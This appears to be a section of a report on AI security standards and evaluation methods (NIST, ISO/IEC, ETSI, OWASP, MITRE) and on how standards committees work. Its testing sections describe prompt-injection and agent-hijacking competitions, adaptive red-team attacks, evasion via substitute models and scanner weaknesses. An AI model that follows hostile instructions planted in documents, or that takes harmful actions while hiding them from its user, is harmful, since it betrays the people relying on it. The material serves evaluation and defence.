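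One outcome is that an organisation has decided how much risk it will accept and told its staff. It receives a 2 for Secure, a 2 for Defend and a 1 for Thwart. Another outcome, understanding the organisation's legal, regulatory and contractual duties on cybersecurity, receives a 1 for Defend but a 3 for Secure. Knowing which business activities depend on AI, and making sure the relevant teams know, receives a 1 for Secure.

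Megas and colleagues based these numbers on experts' judgement and observations from the field, not on a calculation. They call setting priorities "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust the results. They also drew on a literature review, a public workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions in August and September. They give reasons for the high and moderate ratings but no scoring method, so readers cannot check why one outcome got a 1 and another a 2.

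The tables are also evidence of how much of AI security is ordinary security. Where AI raises no special issue, Megas and colleagues write that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Under Secure, they write this for four of the first eight outcomes, all of which concern governance. The proportion could well differ for more technical outcomes, such as detecting an attack.

The profile is still an early draft. NIST labelled the December 2025 version an "initial preliminary draft", which comes before the initial public draft. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, NIST's web page for the project, under the new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

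The draft looks unfinished in places. The Secure references for each of the first eight outcomes include the same two OWASP references, one on general governance and one on supply chains. Several references under Thwart are marked as awaiting further input. The six tables fill about 70 pages, and Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether a spreadsheet or an online tool would be easier to use. Practitioners who have not read the profile have missed a useful preview of NIST's thinking, but the profile is not settled guidance.

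### ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC took longer to produce a security standard for AI. Their working group began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and they published it on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The standard is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI systems. It aims to help them understand the consequences of threats specific to AI, and to describe how to detect and mitigate those threats.

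According to IsecT Limited's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a specialist's guide to the standard, one clause applies general information security to AI, another sets out the types of attack, and a third covers mitigations and how they interact. The interactions matter because one measure can help against several attacks. A limit on queries, for instance, slows both model theft and attempts to overload a service. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. One annex maps the attacks to life cycle stages and to the assets they target, and another describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.

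IsecT argues that the standard focuses too narrowly on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregards accidents, design flaws and threats from insiders. The dishonest employee who mislabelled the pump data worked for a supplier, so the manufacturer might find the pages on poisoning useful. The standard would help less if one of the manufacturer's own engineers had altered the labels.

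ISO/IEC 27090 is formally a standard, but it provides guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it. Practitioners also have to pay to read it. The German standards body, DIN, priced even the final draft of June 2026 from €233.60 in its listing, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). That is a trivial sum for a large company, but an engineer who is only curious will probably turn to a free document.

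Practitioners are more likely to have heard of ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Independent bodies can certify organisations against it, much as they do for ISO/IEC 27001.

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 looks at how an organisation identifies and handles the risks and effects of its AI. Security is one of many concerns, along with others such as fairness and transparency. The auditor might check that someone is responsible for assessing a chatbot's risks and that the assessment took place, but would not need to attack the chatbot. ISO/IEC 27090 is narrower and covers attacks in more detail. According to IsecT, its advice on detecting and mitigating attacks draws on ISO/IEC 42001.

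People could easily confuse the two. ISO/IEC 42001 has "artificial intelligence" in its title and came out three years earlier, and suppliers can show customers a certificate for it. A respondent who names it in a survey about AI security shows some knowledge of AI governance but may know nothing about poisoning or prompt injection. ETSI's list of references includes ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that ETSI did not regard ISO/IEC 42001 as a main source on security.

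### OWASP, MITRE and the agencies' guide to agents

OWASP and MITRE offer more technical detail than most of the official documents, and they can update it without a formal vote. Besides the AI Exchange, OWASP publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious risks in applications that use large language models. Developers can read it in an afternoon. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies, and grew out of a catalogue that MITRE, Microsoft and other partners released in 2020, before any of the government guides.

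The official bodies rely heavily on OWASP and MITRE. ETSI cites OWASP's AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and MITRE's ATLAS under five. The profile by Megas and colleagues cites individual entries, such as the supply chain entry in OWASP's top ten, and seven of its nine authors worked at MITRE. A developer who uses OWASP's material every day may therefore know much of the material that EN 304 223 draws on and still answer "no" when a researcher asks whether they know any standards.

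Unlike standards, the community documents have no fixed edition. Under ETSI's rules, a reference without a date or edition number means the latest version, so the references to OWASP and ATLAS will stay current, while the one to NIST's taxonomy will still point to the 2023 version. But if a contract requires a supplier to follow the AI Exchange, the supplier and the buyer's auditor may read different text a few months apart unless they agree on a date.

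The main government document on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026 together with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, then sets out practices for designing, developing and deploying agents.

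The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends that organisations introduce AI agents in small steps and give them only low-risk tasks, with strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and human oversight. A company might first let an agent sort incoming invoices, and let it approve payments only after it has performed well for some time, if at all. The guide extends free official advice to cover agents, and places their security within existing cybersecurity frameworks.

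The six agencies' guidance also acknowledges that methods and standards for evaluating agents are still immature, as a security officer would conclude after looking for a standard test and finding none. In a passage quoted in a newsletter by TinyFish, an AI vendor, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". Until then, they want organisations to put containing and reversing damage ahead of gains in efficiency.

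### What is free, final and specific

The table compares the main documents as of early December 2026.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Status | Force | Audience | Price | Says how to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC, CISA and partners | Nov 2023 | Final | Voluntary advice | Mainly developers | Free | Recommends testing, sets no method |
| AI Security Code of Practice | UK government | Jan 2025 | Final | Voluntary requirements | Developers, operators, data custodians | Free | Requires testing, sets no method |
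| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Dec 2025 | Final | Voluntary requirements | Developers, operators, data custodians | Free | Requires testing, leaves the method to TS 104 216 |
| TR 104 128 | ETSI | 2025 | Final | Information only | Users of the ETSI standard | Free | Gives examples of implementation |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | NIST | Mar 2025 | Final | Reference only | Designers, developers, evaluators, managers | Free | No, classifies attacks and defences |
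| SP 2400-102 | NIST | Nov 2026 | Draft | Reference only | Same as AI 100-2 | Free | No, classifies attacks and defences |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Dec 2025 | Preliminary draft | Voluntary advice | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Free | No, sets priorities |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC | Oct 2026 | Final | Voluntary advice | Organisations that develop or use AI | Paid (final draft from €233.60) | Advises on detecting attacks |
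| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | Dec 2023 | Final | Voluntary requirements, certifiable | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Paid | No, covers management |
| AI Exchange and top ten | OWASP | Ongoing | Updated continually | Community advice | Developers, security staff | Free | Exchange has a section on testing |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Ongoing | Updated continually | Reference only | Security staff, testers | Free | Describes techniques that testers can copy |
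| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Six agencies | May 2026 | Final | Voluntary advice | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Free | Describes evaluation methods as immature |

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Ten of the 12 entries are free, and only two of those ten are drafts. The other two, both from ISO and IEC, cost money, but a practitioner could learn about most of the same attacks from NIST or OWASP.

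Far fewer documents contain security requirements. Only the UK code and EN 304 223 are free, final, specific to AI security and written as requirements, and they are largely the same text. This helps teams that want to know what to do, because they have one list to follow instead of several competing ones. However, no other free set of requirements makes up for weaknesses in that text, such as its lack of thresholds.

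Whether a usable document exists depends on the reader's job. Model developers have had free official guidelines since November 2023 and free requirements since January 2025. System operators also got requirements in January 2025, but a hospital's purchasing officer still has to turn "due diligence" into a list of questions for suppliers. Auditors are worse off, because most of the entries lack a test method and none sets a general pass mark for resistance to attack. Teams that build agents had no joint government guide until May 2026, and the attack taxonomy focused on their systems is still a draft.

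No official set of AI security requirements existed when researchers interviewed practitioners in 2020, so practitioners' ignorance of one would reveal little about how guidance is delivered or what incentives they have to learn it. The same applies to ISO/IEC 27090 in any survey before October 2026. However, a free set of requirements has been available since January 2025, so the lack of a document can no longer fully explain why some developers and operators do not know of any.

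## How an AI system is tested against a standard

ETSI's EN 304 223 requires a test but leaves its design to the people who run it. Two evaluators could therefore test the same customer-support chatbot, reach opposite verdicts and both be following the standard. One might try 50 well-known jailbreaks and pass the chatbot because only two worked. The other might spend two weeks inventing new attacks and fail it because it leaked one address.

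### What a verdict depends on

An evaluator can judge whether an AI system meets a requirement such as "test for adversarial attack" only after someone has chosen a threat model, a test set, a metric, a pass mark and a rule for retesting.

A threat model describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and resources. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester thinks an attacker is very unlikely to steal the model, so tests it from outside and finds no harmful error. But the threat model includes a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures, finds images that fool the substitute, and tries them on the original. One of them would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails. It would have passed if the threat model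 had been limited to casual users.

The test set is the collection of attacks. OWASP advises testers to start from a public collection and tailor it to the system. For a car dealer's chatbot, the most damaging output might be a quoted price, and a general collection of jailbreaks would probably not include attacks meant to elicit one.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to succeed, so an agent that took the harmful action and then told the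 user would count as having resisted.

An average attack success rate can hide the most serious failures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to make an agent do five things its user had not asked for, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI succeeded 57% of the time on average. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate for data theft may matter more than a high one for harmless emails.

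OWASP uses a qualitative pass mark. A system fails a prompt injection test if the organisation cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. A bank and a games shop could therefore reach different verdicts from identical results. OWASP also lets an evaluator pass a system even if an attack succeeds, provided that an alert and a quick response would limit the damage enough.

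A test result applies only to the version tested. OWASP wants testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, to repeat the test regularly, and to update the attacks. In EN 304 223, ETSI says that a "major" update should prompt a new evaluation, but it does not define "major". An operator that rents its model from another firm may not know when the model changes, so ETSI also recommends that developers offer previews and numbered versions.

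### TS 104 216, the unfinished assessment method

The introduction to EN 304 223 refers to TS 104 216, ETSI's planned specification for assessing conformity, in the present tense, as if readers could already use it. In January 2026, a month after the standard came out, Wired-Gov, a British government news service, described the specification as "currently in development". On 10 June DSIT (2026) told Parliament that it was working in ETSI to produce it. By early December there was no public sign of a finished version.

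Since ETSI lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, a company can conform to EN 304 223 without it. But assessors have no agreed procedure for checking the company's claim, so two of them may ask for quite different evidence. If auditors do not know ETSI's method for testing against the standard, a good explanation is that no usable document describing it has been published.

They could easily mistake another document for it. In January 2026 a different ETSI committee published TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026). It sets out a way to check automatically and repeatedly whether a changing system still conforms, and covers safety, quality and transparency as well as security. It could help with retesting, but somebody still has to decide which attacks to run and what result is acceptable. ETSI also published TR 104 066,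 a July 2024 report on security testing of AI, which *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists.

### Document audits and penetration tests

In a document audit, the assessor reads an organisation's records and usually interviews staff. This suits the many provisions of EN 304 223 that call for records, such as an inventory of assets or an audit trail for models and datasets. An audit can show that a test took place, who ran it and whether anyone acted on the findings, but not that the system would resist an attack. The records can be accurate even when the data is poisoned, as in the case of the pump supplier. ETSI's guide to such documents, TR 104 119, covers formats such as model cards and fact sheets, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS.

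Penetration testers try to break into a system as an intruder would. OWASP divides the testing of agents into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools it can use, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. To check the tools, testers bypass the model and send forbidden requests directly to the access controls. OWASP does not consider a rule enforced if it exists only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

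OWASP recommends a similar test for assistants that look up documents before answering. The tester queries the document index with different users' credentials. If the index returns text that a user has no right to see, the system fails, even if the model does not use it.

Penetration tests of this kind often have clear results, because an access control normally gives the same answer every time. They reveal much less about how often a model will follow hostile instructions in text that it has permission to read. OWASP asks testers to agree on minimum coverage beforehand and to report untested areas as findings, so that nobody assumes those areas passed.

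The main published method is the separate OWASP AI Testing Guide, which has tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data, including one for indirect prompt injection. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage projects.

### Adversarial robustness tests

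Robustness tests mainly apply to predictive models, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors. The tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly and limits how far the input may change, for example by capping the change to any pixel in an image. Software then searches within that limit for a version that the model gets wrong.

In OWASP's procedure, the tester starts with the model's parameters if a realistic attacker could obtain them, because the parameters show which small changes to an input will affect the output most. Otherwise the tester works from the model's answers alone, or attacks a substitute model, as in the horse example. The tester can also try simple changes based on knowledge of the task, such as checking whether the model mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign. The tester stops after finding a feasible input that would cause unacceptable harm, or after spending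 as much effort as the attacker in the threat model would.

Finding a harmful input proves that the weakness exists. Testers can also compare two versions of a model if they keep the limit and search method the same. But a model that resists every change within the limit may still fail outside it. For example, a test that permits only faint changes across the whole image would miss a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. Testing tools mostly repeat published attacks, and OWASP warns that they may offer no protection against new ones.

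Individual tools test for only some of the threats to AI systems. According to OWASP's review, IBM Research's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers four of 15 threats, and Foolbox and DeepSec cover only evasion. Passing Foolbox's tests therefore does not show that a model resists poisoning or data leaks. NIST offers Dioptra, which its *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* describes as a software platform for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. A platform can help evaluators run and compare tests, but they still need to supply a threat model and a pass mark.

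### Red teaming of language models

In red teaming, people play the attacker and adapt to how the system responds. Language models need this kind of testing because an attack can be phrased in endless ways, and a model trained to resist known wording may fail against new wording.

CAISI compared existing attacks with new ones using AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated tasks for agents. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap shows that a fixed test can greatly underestimate an attacker who adapts.

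Repeating an attack also matters, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a larger effect, from a competition with almost 2,000 participants and 22 models. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. But on a subset of the attacks, a single query made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. A supplier could truthfully quote the 3.4%, and a buyer might not realise how few queries an attacker would need.

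In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants attacked 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more secure. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which reduces one source of bias, but the research team included staff from several of the companies whose models were in the competition. Attackers could read the conversation before writing their attack, which is an unrealistic advantage. They had only one turn, so the results do not cover attacks that build up gradually.

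The results of red teaming depend heavily on the testers. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, so a company that hired two average testers might find nothing where a better pair would succeed. Results also depend on which models the attacks were collected from. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will probably make it look safer than it is.

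Red teaming can prove that a particular attack works and show how, but it cannot prove that no attack would work. OWASP publishes a nine-step procedure for prompt injection and, with the Cloud Security Alliance, a separate guide to red teaming agents. Because a model's behaviour varies, OWASP asks red teams testing agents to report how often each attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

### Automated scanners

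Scanners are cheaper than human testers and easy to run after every update. A scanner sends a set of hostile prompts to a model, and a component called the evaluator labels each response as a successful or failed attack. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the evaluator mislabels responses, the score is wrong, even if the attacks are good.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the evaluators in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of these evaluators look for fixed words or patterns, such as the phrases models use to refuse. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and compared the evaluators' labels with a language model's labels for the same responses. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in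 six, and on 97% in one.

Erez and colleagues used a second language model as a referee to find out which evaluator was right. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with the referee on 72% of responses, and the first language model agreed with it on 89%. Garak's evaluators still did better in four categories, so replacing them all would not be the best solution. The team estimates that a reported score can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator.

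The 89% is less certain than it looks because another language model produced the reference labels. The study's first author checked 200 responses and agreed with the labels 93% of the time, but a check by several independent people would have been stronger. The finding that the evaluators disagree does not depend on the reference labels, so a buyer can compare two scan reports on the same model only if the same evaluator labelled the responses.

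Scanners that inspect files can also appear to catch an attack when they have flagged something unrelated. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares scanners, including ones from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent, on agent skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task). All the scanners received the same skills with hostile instructions planted in them, and the researchers also judged whether each scanner's evidence concerned those instructions. This was difficult to judge, and a manual review confirmed the automated classification in 52 of 64 cases (81%).

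A scanner is therefore best for finding known weaknesses and spotting sudden changes between versions. A clean scan means that none of the scanner's attacks produced a response that its evaluator flagged as harmful.

### New official guidance on evaluation

NIST and its partners published several documents on AI evaluation in 2026, mostly about measuring performance. In January CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Another document, NIST AI 800-3, presents statistical models for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark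 scores and illustrates them with results from 22 language models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built on the January draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a document for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which would have exposed many of the errors that Erez and colleagues found. It does not cover red teaming, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results.

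In August NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST presents the framework as suitable for AI systems ranging from statistical models to agents. It could help a hospital plan a security test, but two hospitals might not get comparable results because each organisation builds its own assessment. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

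Security evaluators can learn useful habits from these documents, such as defining what they want to measure before they start, but they will still need OWASP or another source for the attacks.

### One hundred hostile documents

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that reads outside documents, such as customer attachments. An evaluator writes 100 documents containing hostile instructions and uploads each one by the same route as a real attachment. The assistant follows none of the instructions, so the observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

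If each hostile document has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is 2.95%. At any higher rate, 100 failures would be less than 5% likely. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 3%.

| Hostile documents tested, none successful | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes per 1,000 documents at that rate |
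|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The company could therefore see up to about 30 successes in 1,000 similar documents without contradicting the test, though the true number may well be zero. Even a system with a real weakness would often produce a clean result. Attacks on the most resistant model in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, a test of 100 attempts would find nothing about 61% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

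The calculation assumes that the documents are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten attacks and made ten slightly reworded copies of each, the copies of each attack would probably succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test would amount to ten trials, with an upper bound of 26%. Running the same 100 documents five times helps detect unpredictable behaviour but does not provide 500 different attacks.

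The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. But a real attacker can study the assistant's replies and rewrite the document until the attack succeeds. Testing old attacks, however many, can't put an upper bound on the success rate of new ones, so the evaluator should report the 3% with a description of the test set and then red-team the assistant.

Under EN 304 223, the evaluator could conclude that the company had met the requirement to test before deployment. The evaluator would find it harder to decide whether the assistant met the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, because ETSI sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks. ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. Hidden instructions are one such threat, so this duty arguably applies even if every test attack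 fails.

Under OWASP's rule, the assistant has not failed, because the evaluator found no harm. OWASP would still want to know whether the documents matched the system's risks and whether they included some only loosely relevant to the customer's question, since an assistant may retrieve those too. It also warns against dismissing serious outcomes just because they seldom appear in tests. A 3% bound may be tolerable if the assistant can only quote opening hours, but not if it can issue refunds or open other customers' files.

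NIST's catalogue of attacks and ISO/IEC 27090 set no requirements, so a system could not pass or fail against either. NIST's overlay for generative AI may leave quality metrics to each organisation, as its outline for predictive AI does. If so, a company that had set a limit of 1% would have to call the test inconclusive and try about 200 more documents.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

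A certificate can cover a product, service, process, management system, organisation or person, according to CEN and CENELEC's report on AI conformity assessment, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system.

The company that tested its assistant with 100 documents could therefore have accepted a 5% success rate, recorded its reasons and still obtained the certificate. A customer would not be able to learn from the certificate which attacks the company had tried or whether the assistant had resisted them.

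It does have some value for security. An independent body has found that the company has a procedure for identifying risks and assigning responsibility for them, so someone is more likely to notice when a new model version needs testing. Without one, a company might run an excellent test and never repeat it.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification also does not replace an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. BSI, the British standards body, also certifies companies, and its webinar material lists the two as separate standards that its staff audit against (BSI, 2026).

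Certifiers have also begun to offer assessments of AI products. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A performance assessment need not include attacks, so a buyer should ask for the threat model and test report behind any certificate and check that they apply to the version on sale.

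## How the standards are made, and who takes part

Assessors can test a system only against a finished standard. ISO and IEC took about four years to finish ISO/IEC 27090, and CEN-CENELEC is still working on a standard for the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act. Committee members see these documents long before anyone else, so who sits on the committees affects who knows the standards.

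### From proposal to publication

At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies approve a proposal and nominate experts to draft the text. The national bodies then comment and vote on a public draft, and later vote on a final one. Each country has one vote, so a company that wants a change has to persuade its national body. The working group started on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, but ISO and IEC did not release the public draft until April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and took another 18 months to publish the standard.

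CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The UK is one of them, so it can vote on standards for an EU law that is not part of British law. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, then to a formal vote and ratification. In October 2025 the two organisations allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are held for the next edition, so a mistake that a company finds in the draft may remain in the published standard until then.

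Companies can join ETSI directly and help write its technical specifications, which ETSI can publish without the vote by national bodies that a full European standard needs. ETSI turned the UK code into a specification in three months and into a European standard, EN 304 223, in 11 months. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is "usually fast". ETSI also had a head start because the government had already written the text and consulted on it for 12 weeks.

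| Document | Starting point | Public draft | Published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Working group starts, 2022 | Apr 2025 | Oct 2026 | About 4 years |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Finished UK code, Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2025 | 11 months |
| EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC) | EU request, May 2023 | Oct 2025 | 2026 | Over 3 years |
| prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) | Project start, Nov 2024 | May 2026 | Still a draft | 25 months so far |

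AI developers work much faster than standards bodies. Between the start of work on prEN 18282 and its first public draft, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November). This matters most for documents that list attacks or tests, because a set of jailbreaks may be out of date after one model update. More general rules last longer. For example, the rule that agents should have only the permissions they need will still apply to the next model.

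Taking part takes money as well as time. Employers usually pay for their experts' time on committees, and an organisation may need to join its national body first. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could take part because the university's AI network had supported membership of the Swedish committee. Reading a draft can also be expensive. DIN (2026) charges from €149.80 for prEN 18282. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC rely on charging for access to fund their work, and that harmonised standards are usually in high demand. Making those standards free would therefore reduce the organisations' income.

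### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. They do not publish a list of its members, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) describes Europe's standards bodies for AI as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. Of the 143 members the group identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

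The committee got a different answer when it sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission reported that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because a self-employed consultant could be classed as corporate in one and independent in the other. Some members may also not have answered the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

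Neither count shows how many members work for the leading AI developers, or how many have ever trained or attacked a model. The Commission defends a large role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standards work, because they would exclude anyone who sells AI systems.

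The secrecy is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites a code of conduct that commits participants to transparency but also tells them not to reveal, outside the official minutes, who said what without consent. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on them. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked whether the Commission could legally require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November, she called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

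In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard, but only once the Official Journal has cited it. Until then, an engineer outside the committee can follow the work through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. This makes it harder for standards to reach practitioners, because few people will recognise a standard when it is published if they have had little chance to hear about it.

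Small Business Standards represents small firms and chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, and consumer, environmental and trade union organisations also get grants. The Commission admits that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and with a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists small firms among the groups still under-represented in standard-setting. White and Larsson think the low involvement of civil society is hard to overcome, and want academics to participate much more.

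Open-source projects depend on very few people. Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI Exchange, brought its material to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU's cybersecurity standard. Van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, asked OWASP's board not to add a new coordination project to his workload, which already included both committees and the AI Exchange with its 50 experts. According to OWASP, the Exchange now has 83 contributors from 25 countries. Most of them have probably never attended a standards meeting, but their work can still reach the committees. OWASP credits the 383-page *AI Exchange* with shaping both standards.

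Public enquiries seem to attract few outsiders. *BS EN 18282*, BSI's web page for comments on the draft EU cybersecurity standard, shows none, and the page run by CEN-CENELEC's Lithuanian member shows none either. This is weak evidence, because BSI also takes comments by email and experts can comment through their national committees, but it suggests that very few practitioners found the draft on their own and had something to say about it.

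### The cybersecurity duty in Article 15

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This duty would cover, for example, a program that screens job applicants' CVs. A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but must then make its own case that its measures are good enough.

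The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Commission amended the request in 2025 to fit the final Act.

The cybersecurity draft seemed close to completion in early 2025. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told OWASP's board that the working group had approved it and that the Commission and EU countries had been consulting on it since 7 February. In the same month, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their structure, their scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together. The public enquiry on the cybersecurity draft did not begin until 15 May 2026. The review may explain part of this 15-month gap, but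 the Commission has not said which drafts had which problems.

The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act have different aims and define risk differently. ISO management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not give a company a presumption that it complies with the Act.

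The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk systems. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a catalogue entry for the draft, shows that it went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, and was expected to be published in January 2027. The committee seems to have made up the lost time by skipping or shortening later steps. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not whether a CV-screening program can resist an attack.

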